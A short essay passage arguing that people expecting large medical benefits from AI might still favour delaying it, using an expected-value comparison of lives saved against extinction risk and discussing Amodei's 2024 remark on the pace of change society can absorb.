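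Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI can still want a delay. Suppose AI's cures would save 10 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who now die of cancer each year. Postponing the cures by a year would lead to 10 million more deaths. But the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than about one in 800. The calculation counts only deaths, and it works only if people use the extra year to make AI safer.

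Delays in medicine also mean that less is lost by slowing AI. If AI soon produces more promising drugs than trials can test, as Amodei fears, patients would lose little by waiting a few more months for a model that could design even more.

Amodei had already given a reason not to want faster change in 2024, when he wrote in a footnote that the pace he predicted was probably "close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". He did not say what would keep change within those limits. Slow experiments would limit the pace regardless of what anyone wanted, but if the pace depends on people choosing restraint, companies and countries competing for the lead could exceed that pace.
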